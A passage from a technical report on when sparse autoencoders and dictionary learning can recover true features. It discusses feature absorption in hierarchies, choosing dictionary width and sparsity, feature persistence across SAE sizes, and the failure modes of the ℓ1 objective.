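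Many strict rules about which features occur together are therefore harmless. In the example, features 1 and 3 never occur together, but the data still determine both. A feature also doesn't have to occur alone. If France is always active with either Lyon or Paris, but never with both, the planes spanned by the two pairs still intersect along the atom for France.

### Features that always fire together

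Two features that are active in exactly the same samples are companions of each other, so the intersection gives only the plane they span. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating an SAE's dictionary as the unique set of features.

Some information survives. As with the known groups of atoms in Eldar and Mishali's model, an observer may be able to recover the combined contribution p·a₁ + q·a₂ to each sample, although not p and q. For example,

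p·a₁ + q·a₂ = ½(p + q)(a₁ + a₂) + ½(p − q)(a₁ − a₂).

The second dictionary uses two active features whenever the first one does. If activations must be nonnegative, the second dictionary fails whenever q is larger than p. Other alternatives to the first dictionary still work, since any two directions in the plane that enclose all the samples between them will do.

When two features always fire together, sparsity cannot identify their atoms, but independence can if the features' strengths are independent of each other in the samples where they are active. The observer can select those samples, subtract their mean and run ordinary ICA within the plane of the two atoms. This recovers both atoms if at most one of the strengths is Gaussian. ICA on the full data set would fail, because nonnegative activations that always occur together are correlated. The weaker assumption that strengths are independent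 once the support is known is enough to identify the atoms.

### A child that always brings its parent

In a hierarchy, the dependence between features goes one way. Lyon never occurs without France, but France also occurs without Lyon, for instance in texts about wine. The plane spanned by the atoms for France and Lyon intersects the plane spanned by the atoms for France and wine along the atom for France, so the data determine that atom. But every support that contains Lyon also contains France, so the data determine only a plane that contains the atom for Lyon.

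Write a_p and s_p for the parent's atom and activation, and a_c and s_c for the child's. For any number λ,

s_p·a_p + s_c·a_c = (s_p + λs_c)·a_p + s_c·(a_c − λa_p).

Peng and colleagues use this identity to describe what remains ambiguous in a hierarchy. The right-hand side replaces the child's atom with a_c − λa_p and changes the parent's activation to compensate, leaving the parent's atom and the child's activation unchanged. The two sides are identical when the child is inactive. When the child is active, the parent is active too, so the new code uses no additional features.

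Suppose France's atom is (1, 0, 0), Lyon's is (0, 1, 0), and their activations in a sample are 2 and 1, so the observation is (2, 1, 0). With λ = 1, Lyon's atom becomes (−1, 1, 0) and France's activation rises to 3. With λ = −1, Lyon's atom becomes (1, 1, 0) and France's activation falls to 1. The same two features are active in all three codes.

The identity would break down if Lyon ever occurred without France. The rival dictionary would then need to activate France with strength λs_c in a sample that is not about France. This is impossible for negative λ if activations can't be negative, and for positive λ it adds an active feature.

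In a longer chain, the ambiguity grows with each feature. Music is determined, jazz is determined up to adding a multiple of music, and John Coltrane is determined up to adding multiples of both.

Requiring activations to be nonnegative restricts λ. Positive values always work, because they never reduce the parent's activation. A negative value works only if s_p + λs_c is nonnegative in every sample, so the allowed negative values depend on how strong the child can be relative to the parent. If the child can be much stronger, almost no negative values are allowed. Peng and colleagues make this assumption, so every dictionary allowed by the identity has the parent and child active in exactly the same samples as before, although the child's direction remains ambiguous.

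ICA's independence assumption excludes the hierarchy, since a child that is active only when its parent is active can't be independent of it. As with features that always fire together, an assumption about strengths alone would be enough to rule out the rival code. If the strengths of parent and child are uncorrelated in the samples where both are active, their covariance in the rival code is λ times the variance of the child's strength. This is zero only when λ = 0, provided the child's strength varies.

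### Feature absorption

If parent and child always have equal strength, λ can go down to −1. At λ = −1, the parent's activation is zero whenever the child is active, and the child's atom is a_c + a_p. The rival dictionary then uses one active feature where the true one uses two, so any method that rewards sparsity favors the rival.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this behaviour in SAEs and named it feature absorption. Their simplest experiment used four features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when active. One was active in 25% of samples and each of the others in 5%. They trained an SAE with four latents (learned features) and penalised the sum of the latents' activations.

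When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. Chanin and colleagues then made one of the rare features (the child) occur only with the common one (the parent), without changing how often the child occurred. The parent's latent kept the correct atom but stopped firing whenever the child was active. The child's latent learned the sum of both atoms. As the identity predicts, the parent's direction was preserved and a multiple of it was added to the child's.

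They also proved that the penalty rewards absorption. Let the child's learned atom be a_c + δa_p, where δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features are active and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is, the average sum of activations is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

At the frequencies in the experiment, full absorption reduces the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. In the formula, the child's atom grows longer as δ increases. If all atoms must have unit length, the child's activation grows instead, and the sum falls only to 0.27, which is still lower than without absorption.

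Equal strengths are a special case, so Chanin and colleagues also let the parent's strength vary. Absorption became partial, and the activations they report fit the identity closely. When the child was active with strength 1, its latent had an activation of about 1.27. For an atom of unit length, this means that the child's learned direction was proportional to a_c + 0.78a_p, or λ = −0.78. The parent's latent should then have an activation of s_p − 0.78s_c, or zero if that is negative:

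| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Predicted activation of the parent's latent | Observed activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

In another variant, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone in the remaining 5%. All strengths were again 1. Here the absorbing dictionary no longer reconstructs everything, because reconstructing the child alone would require a negative parent activation. The SAE still absorbed part of the parent. When both features were active, the parent's latent activated at only 0.67, which corresponds to a learned child atom of about a_c + 0.33a_p. This partial absorption causes a small error on the rare samples with the child alone but lowers the penalty on the common samples with both features.

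The two results have different causes. With a strict hierarchy, the data don't determine the child's direction, so the penalty determines which of the possible answers is learned. The data with 95% co-occurrence do contain samples that would separate the features, but the training objective gives them too little weight. Absorption can also occur without a penalty on the sum of activations. Chanin and colleagues replaced that penalty with a fixed average number of active latents in a larger simulation with 12 features, and again found a clear absorption pattern.

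### Absorption in language models

Hierarchies in spelling are strict by definition, since the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues studied these hierarchies in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that reads the first letter of a word from the model's activations, and looked for the SAE latent closest to the probe.

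In one SAE, a latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it failed to fire on "short", and a latent specific to that word fired instead. The specific latent's atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the probe's direction. Switching this latent off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. With the probe's direction removed from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect.

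Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. They probably underestimate how common it is, because they counted only cases in which the main latent did not activate and one other latent clearly took over its role.

A latent may look like a reliable detector but have exceptions that nobody would guess. A researcher who relied on the latent for S would miss "short", although the model and the SAE's reconstruction both contain the information.

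### Attempts to explain and remove it

One proposed remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which reconstructs its input several times, first with a small set of latents and then with larger sets that include the small one. The small set has no room for specific features such as "short", so its general latents must also activate on inputs that contain them. Chanin and colleagues found that this creates a different problem, called hedging, in which a latent in a small set mixes in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own, because this reduces the reconstruction error. Adjusting how heavily each set's reconstruction is weighted improved the balance between the two problems but removed neither.

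Peng and colleagues argue that absorption results largely from allowing too few active features. They trained SAEs of different sizes on text embeddings, vectors that represent whole passages, and tracked the features for words that start with "a". In an SAE with 512 atoms, one latent activated on between 88% and 100% of the words with each of four prefixes. With 2,048 atoms, the corresponding latent activated on only 24% of words starting with "ab", 34% with "ap" and 39% with "as", and each of these prefixes had its own latent. The atom for "ab" was 0.85 times the "ab" atom plus 0.36 times the "a" atom of their largest SAE, which again is a child plus a multiple of its parent.

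In still larger SAEs the general feature for "a" returned, as Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem for hierarchies predicts. They had also allowed more active features in the larger SAEs, 128 instead of 32. When they allowed 128 in the smaller SAEs too, the temporary loss of the general feature disappeared. This may explain why Chanin and colleagues saw more absorption in wider SAEs, where the number of active latents did not necessarily grow with the width. The comparison of atoms needs some caution, because it treats the directions in the largest SAE as the true ones. In a strict hierarchy, the data determine a child's direction only up to adding a multiple of its parent's direction. The evidence about which words activate each latent doesn't have this problem.

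Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a related merger pays off. They use "absorption" for the case in which several children, such as apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction for fruit. Suppose q children are active, each with a part of its own of size α in addition to the shared part, and the objective charges a price for each active feature. Keeping the children separate costs q times that price. Using only the shared direction costs the price once but leaves an error of qα², if the children's own parts are at right angles. Merging is therefore cheaper when the price is above

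α²q/(q − 1).

For α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.375 with three. Merging a single active child into the shared direction never helps, because it does not reduce the number of active features.

These explanations assume the researcher knows which features form a hierarchy. The usual test is whether the parent is active in every sample that contains the child. *Tree SAE* (2026) shows that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a feature that is active very often will pass as the parent of many unrelated features. In one example, a latent appeared to be the child of another only because the other had a spurious low activation whenever the supposed child fired. *Tree SAE* therefore adds a reconstruction test, which correctly identified the two as unrelated.

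## When the number of features is unknown

The theorems so far mostly compare dictionaries that all have m atoms. A researcher training an SAE has to choose its width without knowing m, and also has to guess k, the number of active features.

The dictionary's width has to be limited in some way. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that a dictionary with as many atoms as samples can reproduce any data set perfectly, because every sample can be its own atom. This dictionary needs only one active feature per sample, so it looks sparser than the true dictionary even though it only stores the data.

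Under the conditions of Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, a rival dictionary whose size m̄ is less than m cannot reproduce all the samples with k-sparse codes to within the theorem's tolerance. The fit therefore reveals when a guess at the number of features is too small, but not when it is too large.

### An oversized dictionary

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem uses a family of supports in which every feature belongs to r supports and is the only feature that those r supports share. If the rival has m̄ ≥ m atoms and k-sparse codes that fit the data, it must still contain at least

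m − (r − 1)(m̄ − m)

of the true atoms, up to the same error as before.

Suppose 100 features are arranged in a 10 × 10 square and the supports are its rows and columns, so k = 10 and r = 2. If a researcher guesses m̄ = 110, at least 100 − 10 = 90 of the true atoms are still recovered.

The number comes from counting places, as with the circle of six features. The 20 supports have ten places each, so the rival's atoms must fill 200 places. Two rows have no feature in common, and neither do two columns, so an atom can fill at most two places, one in a row and one in a column. An atom that fills two lies where the row's subspace meets the column's, which makes it a true atom. If p of the 110 atoms fill two places and the others fill at most one, then

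2p + (110 − p) ≥ 200,

so p is at least 90.

No better guarantee is possible here. Replacing each of ten true atoms with two directions, one from its row's subspace and one from its column's, gives a dictionary of 110 atoms that still explains every sample with ten active features, though only 90 of its atoms are true. A dictionary of 200 atoms can do the same without containing any true atom, by using ten arbitrary directions from each row's subspace and ten from each column's.

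The theorem does not determine which 90 of the 110 atoms are true. Comparing two solutions gives a clue, because each lacks at most ten true atoms, so they must share at least 80 true atoms. The larger guess also requires more data. Each support needs just over (k − 1) C(m̄, k) samples, which is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ at m̄ = 100 and about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ at m̄ = 110.

The guarantee weakens quickly as r grows:

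| Family of supports (m = 100, k = 10) | r | True atoms guaranteed at m̄ = 101 | At m̄ = 110 | Largest m̄ covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows and columns of a square | 2 | 99 | 90 | 199 |
| Runs of ten neighbours on a circle | 10 | 91 | 10 | 111 |
| Every set of ten features | 1.7 × 10¹² | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last row is less demanding than it looks. If every set of ten features occurs, those sets include the rows and columns of a square, and the researcher can apply the theorem to those alone. With the circle, the researcher needs all 100 runs, because isolating each feature requires both the run that starts with it and the run that ends with it.

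On the circle, an overestimate of 12% is enough to lose every true atom, so the loss is not just a weakness of the proof. A rival dictionary can contain one direction from the plane spanned by each pair of neighbouring atoms, plus a second direction from 12 of these planes, spaced at most nine apart. Each run of ten features contains nine of these planes, at least one of which supplies two directions, so the dictionary has ten independent directions for every run. It therefore fits all the data with ten active features per sample, although none of its 112 atoms is a true one.

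In general, the guarantee requires the overestimate m̄ − m to be smaller than m/(r − 1). It covers doubling the number of atoms only when r = 1, meaning every feature appears alone. Researchers often train SAEs at widths that differ by factors of two, so this theorem gives them little assurance.

### Trading atoms for active features

Peng and colleagues treat the number of atoms and the number of active features as two costs. Write k̄ for the largest number of features that the rival uses on any input. Their theorem covers rivals that meet at least one of these conditions:

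- m̄ = m and k̄ = k.
- k̄ < k, with any finite number of atoms.
- m̄ < m and k̄ < 2k.

If such a rival dictionary reproduces every input exactly, it has the same atoms as the true dictionary, possibly in a different order. So no dictionary that reproduces every input exactly can use fewer active features than the true one, and one with fewer atoms must use at least 2k active features on some input.

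The factor of two can't be raised in general. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and only one is active at a time. A dictionary with just the first two atoms can also represent every sample, but it needs two active features for samples along the third atom.

The theorem requires the codes to be rich, meaning that for every set of k features, the codes that use only those features do not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. For k ≥ 2 no finite data set is rich, because finitely many codes lie on finitely many lines. The richness condition thus excludes the dictionary with one atom per sample without limiting m̄. But it also requires every combination of k features to occur, so it excludes all the strict rules of the previous section, such as Lyon never appearing without France.

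Both dictionaries must also have unit atoms, nonnegative activations and a form of stability. For the rival B, stability means that, for some fixed γ > 0, ‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k̄ nonzero entries. This excludes the oversized rivals described above. In the square, for example, the ten atoms that replace a row and the ten that replace a column lie in a 19-dimensional space, so they are linearly dependent. Training does not enforce stability, but when it holds, the argument that Peng and colleagues use for m̄ = m also works for larger dictionaries and shows that a rival with k̄ = k contains every true atom.

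The proof that smaller dictionaries need 2k active features has three steps:

1. By richness, the span of any k true atoms lies inside the span of a single rival support. Otherwise finitely many smaller subspaces would have to cover it, which is impossible.
2. Each true atom is therefore a combination of certain rival atoms. Up to 2k true atoms are linearly independent, so together they use at least as many rival atoms as there are true ones. Any k true atoms fit in one rival support, so together they use at most k̄.
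3. If k̄ < 2k, these two facts make it possible to pair every true atom with a different rival atom that it uses, so m̄ ≥ m.

The third step uses Hall's theorem, by which such a pairing exists unless some group of true atoms uses fewer rival atoms than the group has members. If such groups exist, a smallest one must have more than 2k members. Peng and colleagues link its members into a tree in which each link stands for a different rival atom that both ends use. A part of the tree with 2k links has 2k + 1 members, which can be split into two sides so that every link joins one side to the other. The smaller side has at most k members, and because every link has an end there, those members use all 2k of the linking rival atoms. This contradicts the second step.

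For almost every true dictionary, a sharper bound holds:

k̄ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(m − m̄)/m, if m̄ > d.

The bound comes from counting unknowns. Specifying the directions of the m true atoms takes m(d − 1) free numbers. The rival dictionary has m̄(d − 1) free numbers of its own, plus k̄ − 1 for each true atom, and this total must be at least m(d − 1). With d = 768, m = 4,096 and k = 40, a dictionary with three quarters as many atoms would need at least 193 active features on some input. The bound and the theorem both concern exact reconstruction, which no trained SAE achieves.

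### What a small dictionary recovers

Peng and colleagues' second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately correct. The learned dictionary has m̄ < m atoms and uses at most k of them per input. Its average squared error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible for a stable dictionary of that size.

Every input must have exactly k active features. Whenever one feature is active, every other feature must have at least a fixed probability ρ of being inactive, so no feature can always accompany another. For any given set of active features, their strengths lie between 0 and 1, and their joint probability density stays between two positive constants.

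Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which feature i is active, and let T(m̄) be the sum of these shares over all but the m̄ most common features. T(m̄) is the average number of active features per input that the dictionary has no room for. The theorem guarantees the recovery of every feature with

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m̄).

A feature is recovered if some learned atom has a cosine similarity above a chosen level η with the feature's true atom, and if that atom's latent, with a suitable threshold, detects when the feature is active with an F1 score above η. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The constant C depends on η and k but not on m or m̄.

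The proof starts from a dictionary that keeps only the m̄ most common features. Its average error is at most k · T(m̄), so the learned dictionary's error can't be much larger. If a feature is common compared with T(m̄), the learned dictionary must therefore reconstruct most of the supports that contain it well. For each of these supports, the learned dictionary has a support with nearly the same span. By regularity, every other feature is missing from some of these supports, so the intersection of their spans is close to a single line.

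If the shares fall in proportion to 1/i², the guarantee covers about the √(m̄/C) most common features, so quadrupling the width doubles the number of features guaranteed. However, C in the proof grows faster than (8k)ᵏ⁻¹, and it exceeds 10⁷⁷ for k = 32, the smallest value that Peng and colleagues use on real embeddings. With C that large, the theorem guarantees no features until the dictionary has room for essentially all of them. Peng and colleagues say that the bound is not tight, and in their simulations SAEs recover a much larger share of the atoms than it guarantees. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect SAEs to recover common features first, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how many they will recover.

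A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies, which are not regular. The features form families of one parent and two children. Whenever a family is active, its parent and exactly one child are active, and each child has at least a fixed chance of being the active one. If the parent's share is at least C times the total share of the families beyond the ⌊m̄/3⌋ most common, the learned dictionary has a separate latent for the parent and for each child, and each latent detects its feature with an F1 above η. The theorem covers only the detection of when features are active, not the recovery of their atoms, because adding multiples of the parent's atom to a child's atom leaves the data unchanged.

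The density condition excludes parents and children of equal strength, which led to full absorption in the previous section. If a pet is always a cat or a dog and every strength is 1, using the two directions "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog" takes fewer atoms and fewer active features than using separate atoms for pet, cat and dog. A wider SAE would therefore not favour the true atoms.

### Features that persist

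Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from these theorems: many features of a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones, SAEs trained on different data should share features, and wide enough SAEs should have latents for both parents and children.

The predictions were tested on two models that turn texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 with 3,072 dimensions and llama-embed-nemotron-8b with 4,096. TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 were trained on about 90 million embedded texts, with k increasing from 32 to 128 as the width increased. Two atoms from different SAEs match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, and each atom can have at most one match in any other SAE. An atom is persistent if it has a match in every larger SAE.

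| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Gemini, smaller SAE retrained with k = 128 | Nemotron, smaller SAE retrained with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

The number of persistent atoms grows with width, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini, as the recovery principle predicts. Matching latents by when they activate instead of by direction gives 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron at width 4,096. Common features are more likely to persist. At widths of 16,384 and above, a randomly chosen persistent feature is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time.

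The test of the second prediction used SAEs of width 16,384, trained on the full data and on four subsets, including the datasets built from Wikipedia and the datasets that were not. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms had a match in an SAE trained on different data. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and the median was 1%.

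For the third, they looked for latents that detect the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the taxonomic groups of species. For each category they chose the best latent and threshold on half of the labelled data and tested them on the rest. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. Some parent features, including the one for words starting with "a" described in the previous section, disappeared at medium widths and then returned. For "a", this happened only when the smaller SAEs had a lower k.

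### Other explanations for persistence

Chance cannot explain the matches, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions have cosine similarities of about 0.02, far below 0.7. But there are still several possible explanations other than a unique set of atoms.

The cutoff allows a lot of mixing. The sum of two perpendicular unit atoms has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them, so an equal blend of two features still counts as a match for either one. Two atoms that match the same third atom can therefore be perpendicular to each other. This means many latents can be impure even when the persistence rate is high.

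Blends can also persist. If two features almost always occur together in the training texts, SAEs of every width may learn their sum. The subsets used for the second prediction are similar, since both sides consist largely of questions and answers, and the full data set contains all four. Combinations that are frequent in one subset are therefore likely to be frequent in another.

PCA is also an easy baseline to beat, because when the data vary about equally along several directions, a small change in the data can rotate the principal components among them. Clustering would be a harder test, because the centres of obvious clusters should also reappear in new data. Peng and colleagues ran k-means clustering for a different comparison, of how clusters and SAE features change as their number grows. All the clusters shrink, whereas wider SAEs keep about as many broad features and add rare ones.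 They caution that the width and k partly determine this pattern in advance.

F1 may also have improved for the simpler reason that there were more latents to choose from. The best of 131,072 latents should detect a given category at least as well as the best of 512, even if none of the latents is a true atom. This doesn't explain why the latent for "a" got worse before it got better, but the effect of k explains much of that.

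Simulations with known atoms suggest what to expect if the theory is right. Peng and colleagues generated data in 512 dimensions from 4,096 atoms, with exactly eight active at a time. In their main setting, 94% to 96% of latents persisted by activation at a stricter cutoff of 0.8. The figures for real embeddings are lower, as expected if the assumptions hold only roughly. But the simulated data all contain atoms, so they can't show how much persistence would occur without them.

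Comparing the two embedding models suggests that some of the features come from the texts and not from one model's geometry. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the widest Gemini SAE have activations that correlate at 0.7 or more with those of a latent in the Nemotron SAE. However, any topic common enough for both models to represent would also produce correlated latents.

### Too few active features

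The recovery principle assumes that k is correct. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when k is wrong. They mostly used BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents per sample over a batch instead of the number in each sample, so k can be a fraction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is active in 40% of samples, so an average of 2 are active per sample. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with k = 2 learned all five atoms. They then started another SAE at the true atoms but set k to 1.8. Training moved it away from them, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first. When the correlation was −0.4, they gained a negative component instead, and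 when it was zero, the features did not mix. Below k = 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

The true dictionary does worse because the SAE can't use all of its atoms at once. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone in 20% of samples and together in another 20%, and the SAE may use only one latent at a time. With the true atoms, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are active, so the average squared error is 0.2. Tilting the first atom towards the second, to the direction (0.6, 0.4), raises the error from 0 to 0.31 when the first feature is alone, but lowers it from 1 to 0.08 when both are active. The average therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

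Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this is not special to two features. Consider samples in which feature i fires with strength sᵢ, while feature j is active with strength sⱼ but misses the cut. Tilting atom i slightly, from aᵢ to a multiple of aᵢ + εaⱼ, changes the error in these samples from sⱼ² to

(sⱼ − εsᵢ)² / (1 + ε²),

which initially falls at a rate of 2sᵢsⱼ. In all other samples, the error rises only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore always helps, and the true dictionary is not even a local minimum.

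The proof doesn't quite match the experiment. It predicts a positive tilt for any two features that are ever active together, even if they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, but the trained SAEs did not mix features at zero correlation and mixed them negatively at a correlation of −0.4. A likely reason is that the proof omits the constant vector that a real SAE adds to its output. This vector can supply the average contribution of the features that are left out, so the atoms absorb only the part that depends on which other features are active.

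A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features active at once. With k = 11, the SAE learned the true features. With k = 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures. With k = 5, every latent was affected, and those for the most common features were affected most. At k = 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

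Whether k started too high or too low also mattered. An SAE whose k was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, but one that started at k = 2 and also ended at 11 did not fully recover them.

### Too few latents

An SAE that is too narrow has a similar problem. Its latents absorb parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own, which is the feature hedging mentioned in the previous section.

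Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the same 50 features. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most common features are active at a time, and the latents were cleanest when k was close to 7.6. Even then, the latents contained parts of the rarer features.

This does not contradict the principle that common features should survive in a small dictionary, because the recovery theorem concerns dictionaries that leave out very little, while hedging appears in those that leave out a lot. Here the omitted features account for 11 − 7.6 = 3.4 active features per sample, and even the most common feature is active in only about a third of samples. Since C is much larger than 1, no feature comes close to meeting the condition pᵢ ≥ C · T(m̄).

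Peng and colleagues found similar mixtures in their smaller SAEs. One latent in an SAE of width 4,096 fired on the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. When they rewrote its atom as a combination of atoms from their widest SAE, the largest weights were 0.68 for transformation in general, 0.20 for the films, 0.17 for change and 0.16 for electrical transformers.

The experiment with 25 latents also suggests that the best k depends on the width, so a value that suits the widest SAE may be too high for a narrow one. This may explain why raising k had mixed effects in the smaller embedding SAEs. At widths of 512 and 4,096, setting k = 128 kept the parent feature "a" from disappearing, but fewer atoms persisted.

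### Finding k without knowing the features

Mixing makes atoms more alike, because many of them absorb parts of the same features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose training SAEs with different values of k and comparing the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. In the experiment with 50 features, this average was lowest when k was 11, the true value. It was still roughly lowest at 11 when they represented the features in only 40 dimensions, which made the true atoms overlap.

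They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. For both models, the average similarity rose sharply once k fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that had to recognise a concept from a few latents also did best at about k = 200, on a benchmark of over 100 tasks. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have k below 100, which would make mixing common.

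The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that very low values of k are harmful, but weaker evidence for any particular value. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity is almost flat over a wide range of k above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

Low similarity also doesn't prove that the atoms are the true ones. Peng and colleagues report that the median cosine similarity among their latents for prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072, where k was also twice as high. They take this as a sign that mixtures had separated into atoms. But in a strict hierarchy, perpendicular directions are only one of many choices that fit the data equally well.

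There may be no single correct k for all latents. At k = 750 in another layer of Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner than at k = 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others, because BatchTopK applies the same cutoff to all of them. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, did much better on the benchmark at high k. In the experiment with 50 features, they also settled near the true average of 11 active features over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

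## From a unique answer to an algorithm that finds it

The uniqueness theorems compare finished solutions, but they give no practical way to find one.

### Hard problems and false minima

Even when the dictionary is known, finding the sparsest code for a single observation is NP-hard, as Gribonval and Schnass (2009) point out in *Dictionary Identification*. Checking the dictionary's spark to confirm that the code is unique is also NP-hard.

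When the dictionary is also unknown, most methods start from a guess and alternate between improving the codes and improving the atoms. They can get stuck even if the best solution is unique. For example, suppose three perpendicular features, a₁, a₂ and a₃, are equally common and never active together. With three atoms and one active atom per sample, only the true dictionary reproduces the data exactly. But a method might start with two atoms along a₁ and the third halfway between a₂ and a₃. Turning the third atom towards a₂ lowers the error on the a₂ samples by as much as it raises the error on the a₃ samples. The spare atom along a₁ would have to turn a long way before it fitted any of these samples better than the third atom does. No small change to the atoms therefore reduces the error.

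Many methods also replace the number of nonzero activations with the sum of their absolute values, ‖s‖₁. For a known dictionary, minimising ‖s‖₁ subject to As = x is a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently, and the solution is the sparsest code if that code is sparse enough. When the dictionary is unknown, minimising the total over all samples is not a convex problem, even with atoms of fixed length. Swapping two atoms gives an equally good dictionary, but halfway between the two dictionaries those atoms coincide, and the dictionary may no longer reproduce the data. Reordering the m atoms and flipping their signs gives 2ᵐ·m! equivalent dictionaries.

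### What the ℓ1 cost rewards

The sum of absolute values, or ℓ1 cost, can also have the wrong minimum. Let a₁ and a₂ be perpendicular unit atoms whose features have strength 1 when active. The features are active together with probability p, and each is active alone with probability q. The average cost of the true dictionary is 2p + 2q.

Now replace a₂ with the normalised sum b = (a₁ + a₂)/√2, and let the learned activations be negative where necessary. Then

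a₁ + a₂ = √2·b and a₂ = √2·b − a₁.

A sample with both features costs √2, one with only the first costs 1, and one with only the second costs 1 + √2. The average is

√2·p + (2 + √2)q,

which is below 2p + 2q once p exceeds about 2.41q.

Moving the atom slightly towards b can lower the average cost even when moving it all the way doesn't. Tilting a₂ towards a₁ by a small angle t changes the average cost by about (q − p)t. So when p > q, meaning that a sample with one feature is more likely than not to contain the other, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum. A necessary condition that Gribonval and Schnass prove for general data reduces to p ≤ q in this example.

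The correlated pair from the beginning of the report crosses this line, with both features on in 64 of 1,000 samples and each on alone in 36. The best tilt t satisfies sin t = (p − q)/(p + q) = 0.28, so t is about 16 degrees.

| Second atom | ℓ1 cost, all strengths 1 | Nonzeros, all strengths 1 | Nonzeros, strengths vary freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ (true) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| a₂ tilted 16° towards a₁ | 196 | 236 | 236 |
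| Normalised sum b | 213 | 172 | 236 |

If every strength is 1, the wrong dictionary also has the lower nonzero count, because b represents 64 samples with one activation instead of two. If the strengths vary freely, a sample u·a₁ + v·a₂ lies along b only when u = v, which has probability zero. Replacing a₂ with b then saves no activations on samples with both features and adds one whenever the second feature appears alone. The true dictionary therefore has the lower count for any p, as long as q is above zero.

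Varying feature strengths do not fix the ℓ1 objective in the same way. A small tilt lowers the objective by tv on a sample with both features and raises it by tv on a sample with only the second. If the second feature has the same average strength in both kinds of sample, the threshold is still p = q.

Random signs fix this problem, at least locally. If the two activations have the same sign as often as opposite signs, whatever their strengths, a tilt that lowers the sparsity penalty on a₁ + a₂ raises it by as much on a₁ − a₂. The true dictionary then remains a local minimum however often the features occur together. Most SAEs lack this protection because their activations are nonnegative.

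### Guarantees for square dictionaries

Cohen and Gillis note in their survey of earlier work that proofs that an algorithm recovers the dictionary usually need strong assumptions on the codes. The results for square dictionaries (m = d) show how these assumptions help.

Gribonval and Schnass assume that each feature is active with probability θ, independently of the others, and that the strengths are independent Gaussian variables. They also require that, for every atom, the square root of the sum of its squared cosines with all the other atoms is below 1 − θ by some margin. With a number of samples proportional to m log m, the true dictionary is then a local minimum of the ℓ1 cost with high probability. This result avoids the combinatorial sample counts of the theorems that assume no distribution, and it allows some samples to have many active features. An algorithm still has to start close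 enough to the right minimum.

Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, sharpen the condition until it is almost necessary. They also treat codes with exactly k active features, chosen uniformly at random. With unlimited data, the true dictionary is a local minimum if its coherence μ satisfies

√k·μ < 1 − (k − 1)/(m − 1).

For m = 768 and k = 40, a coherence below 0.15 is enough to satisfy Wu and Yu's condition, which concerns the average objective over random codes with random signs. At the same coherence, the test for a known dictionary covers only three active features, but it guarantees uniqueness for every code.

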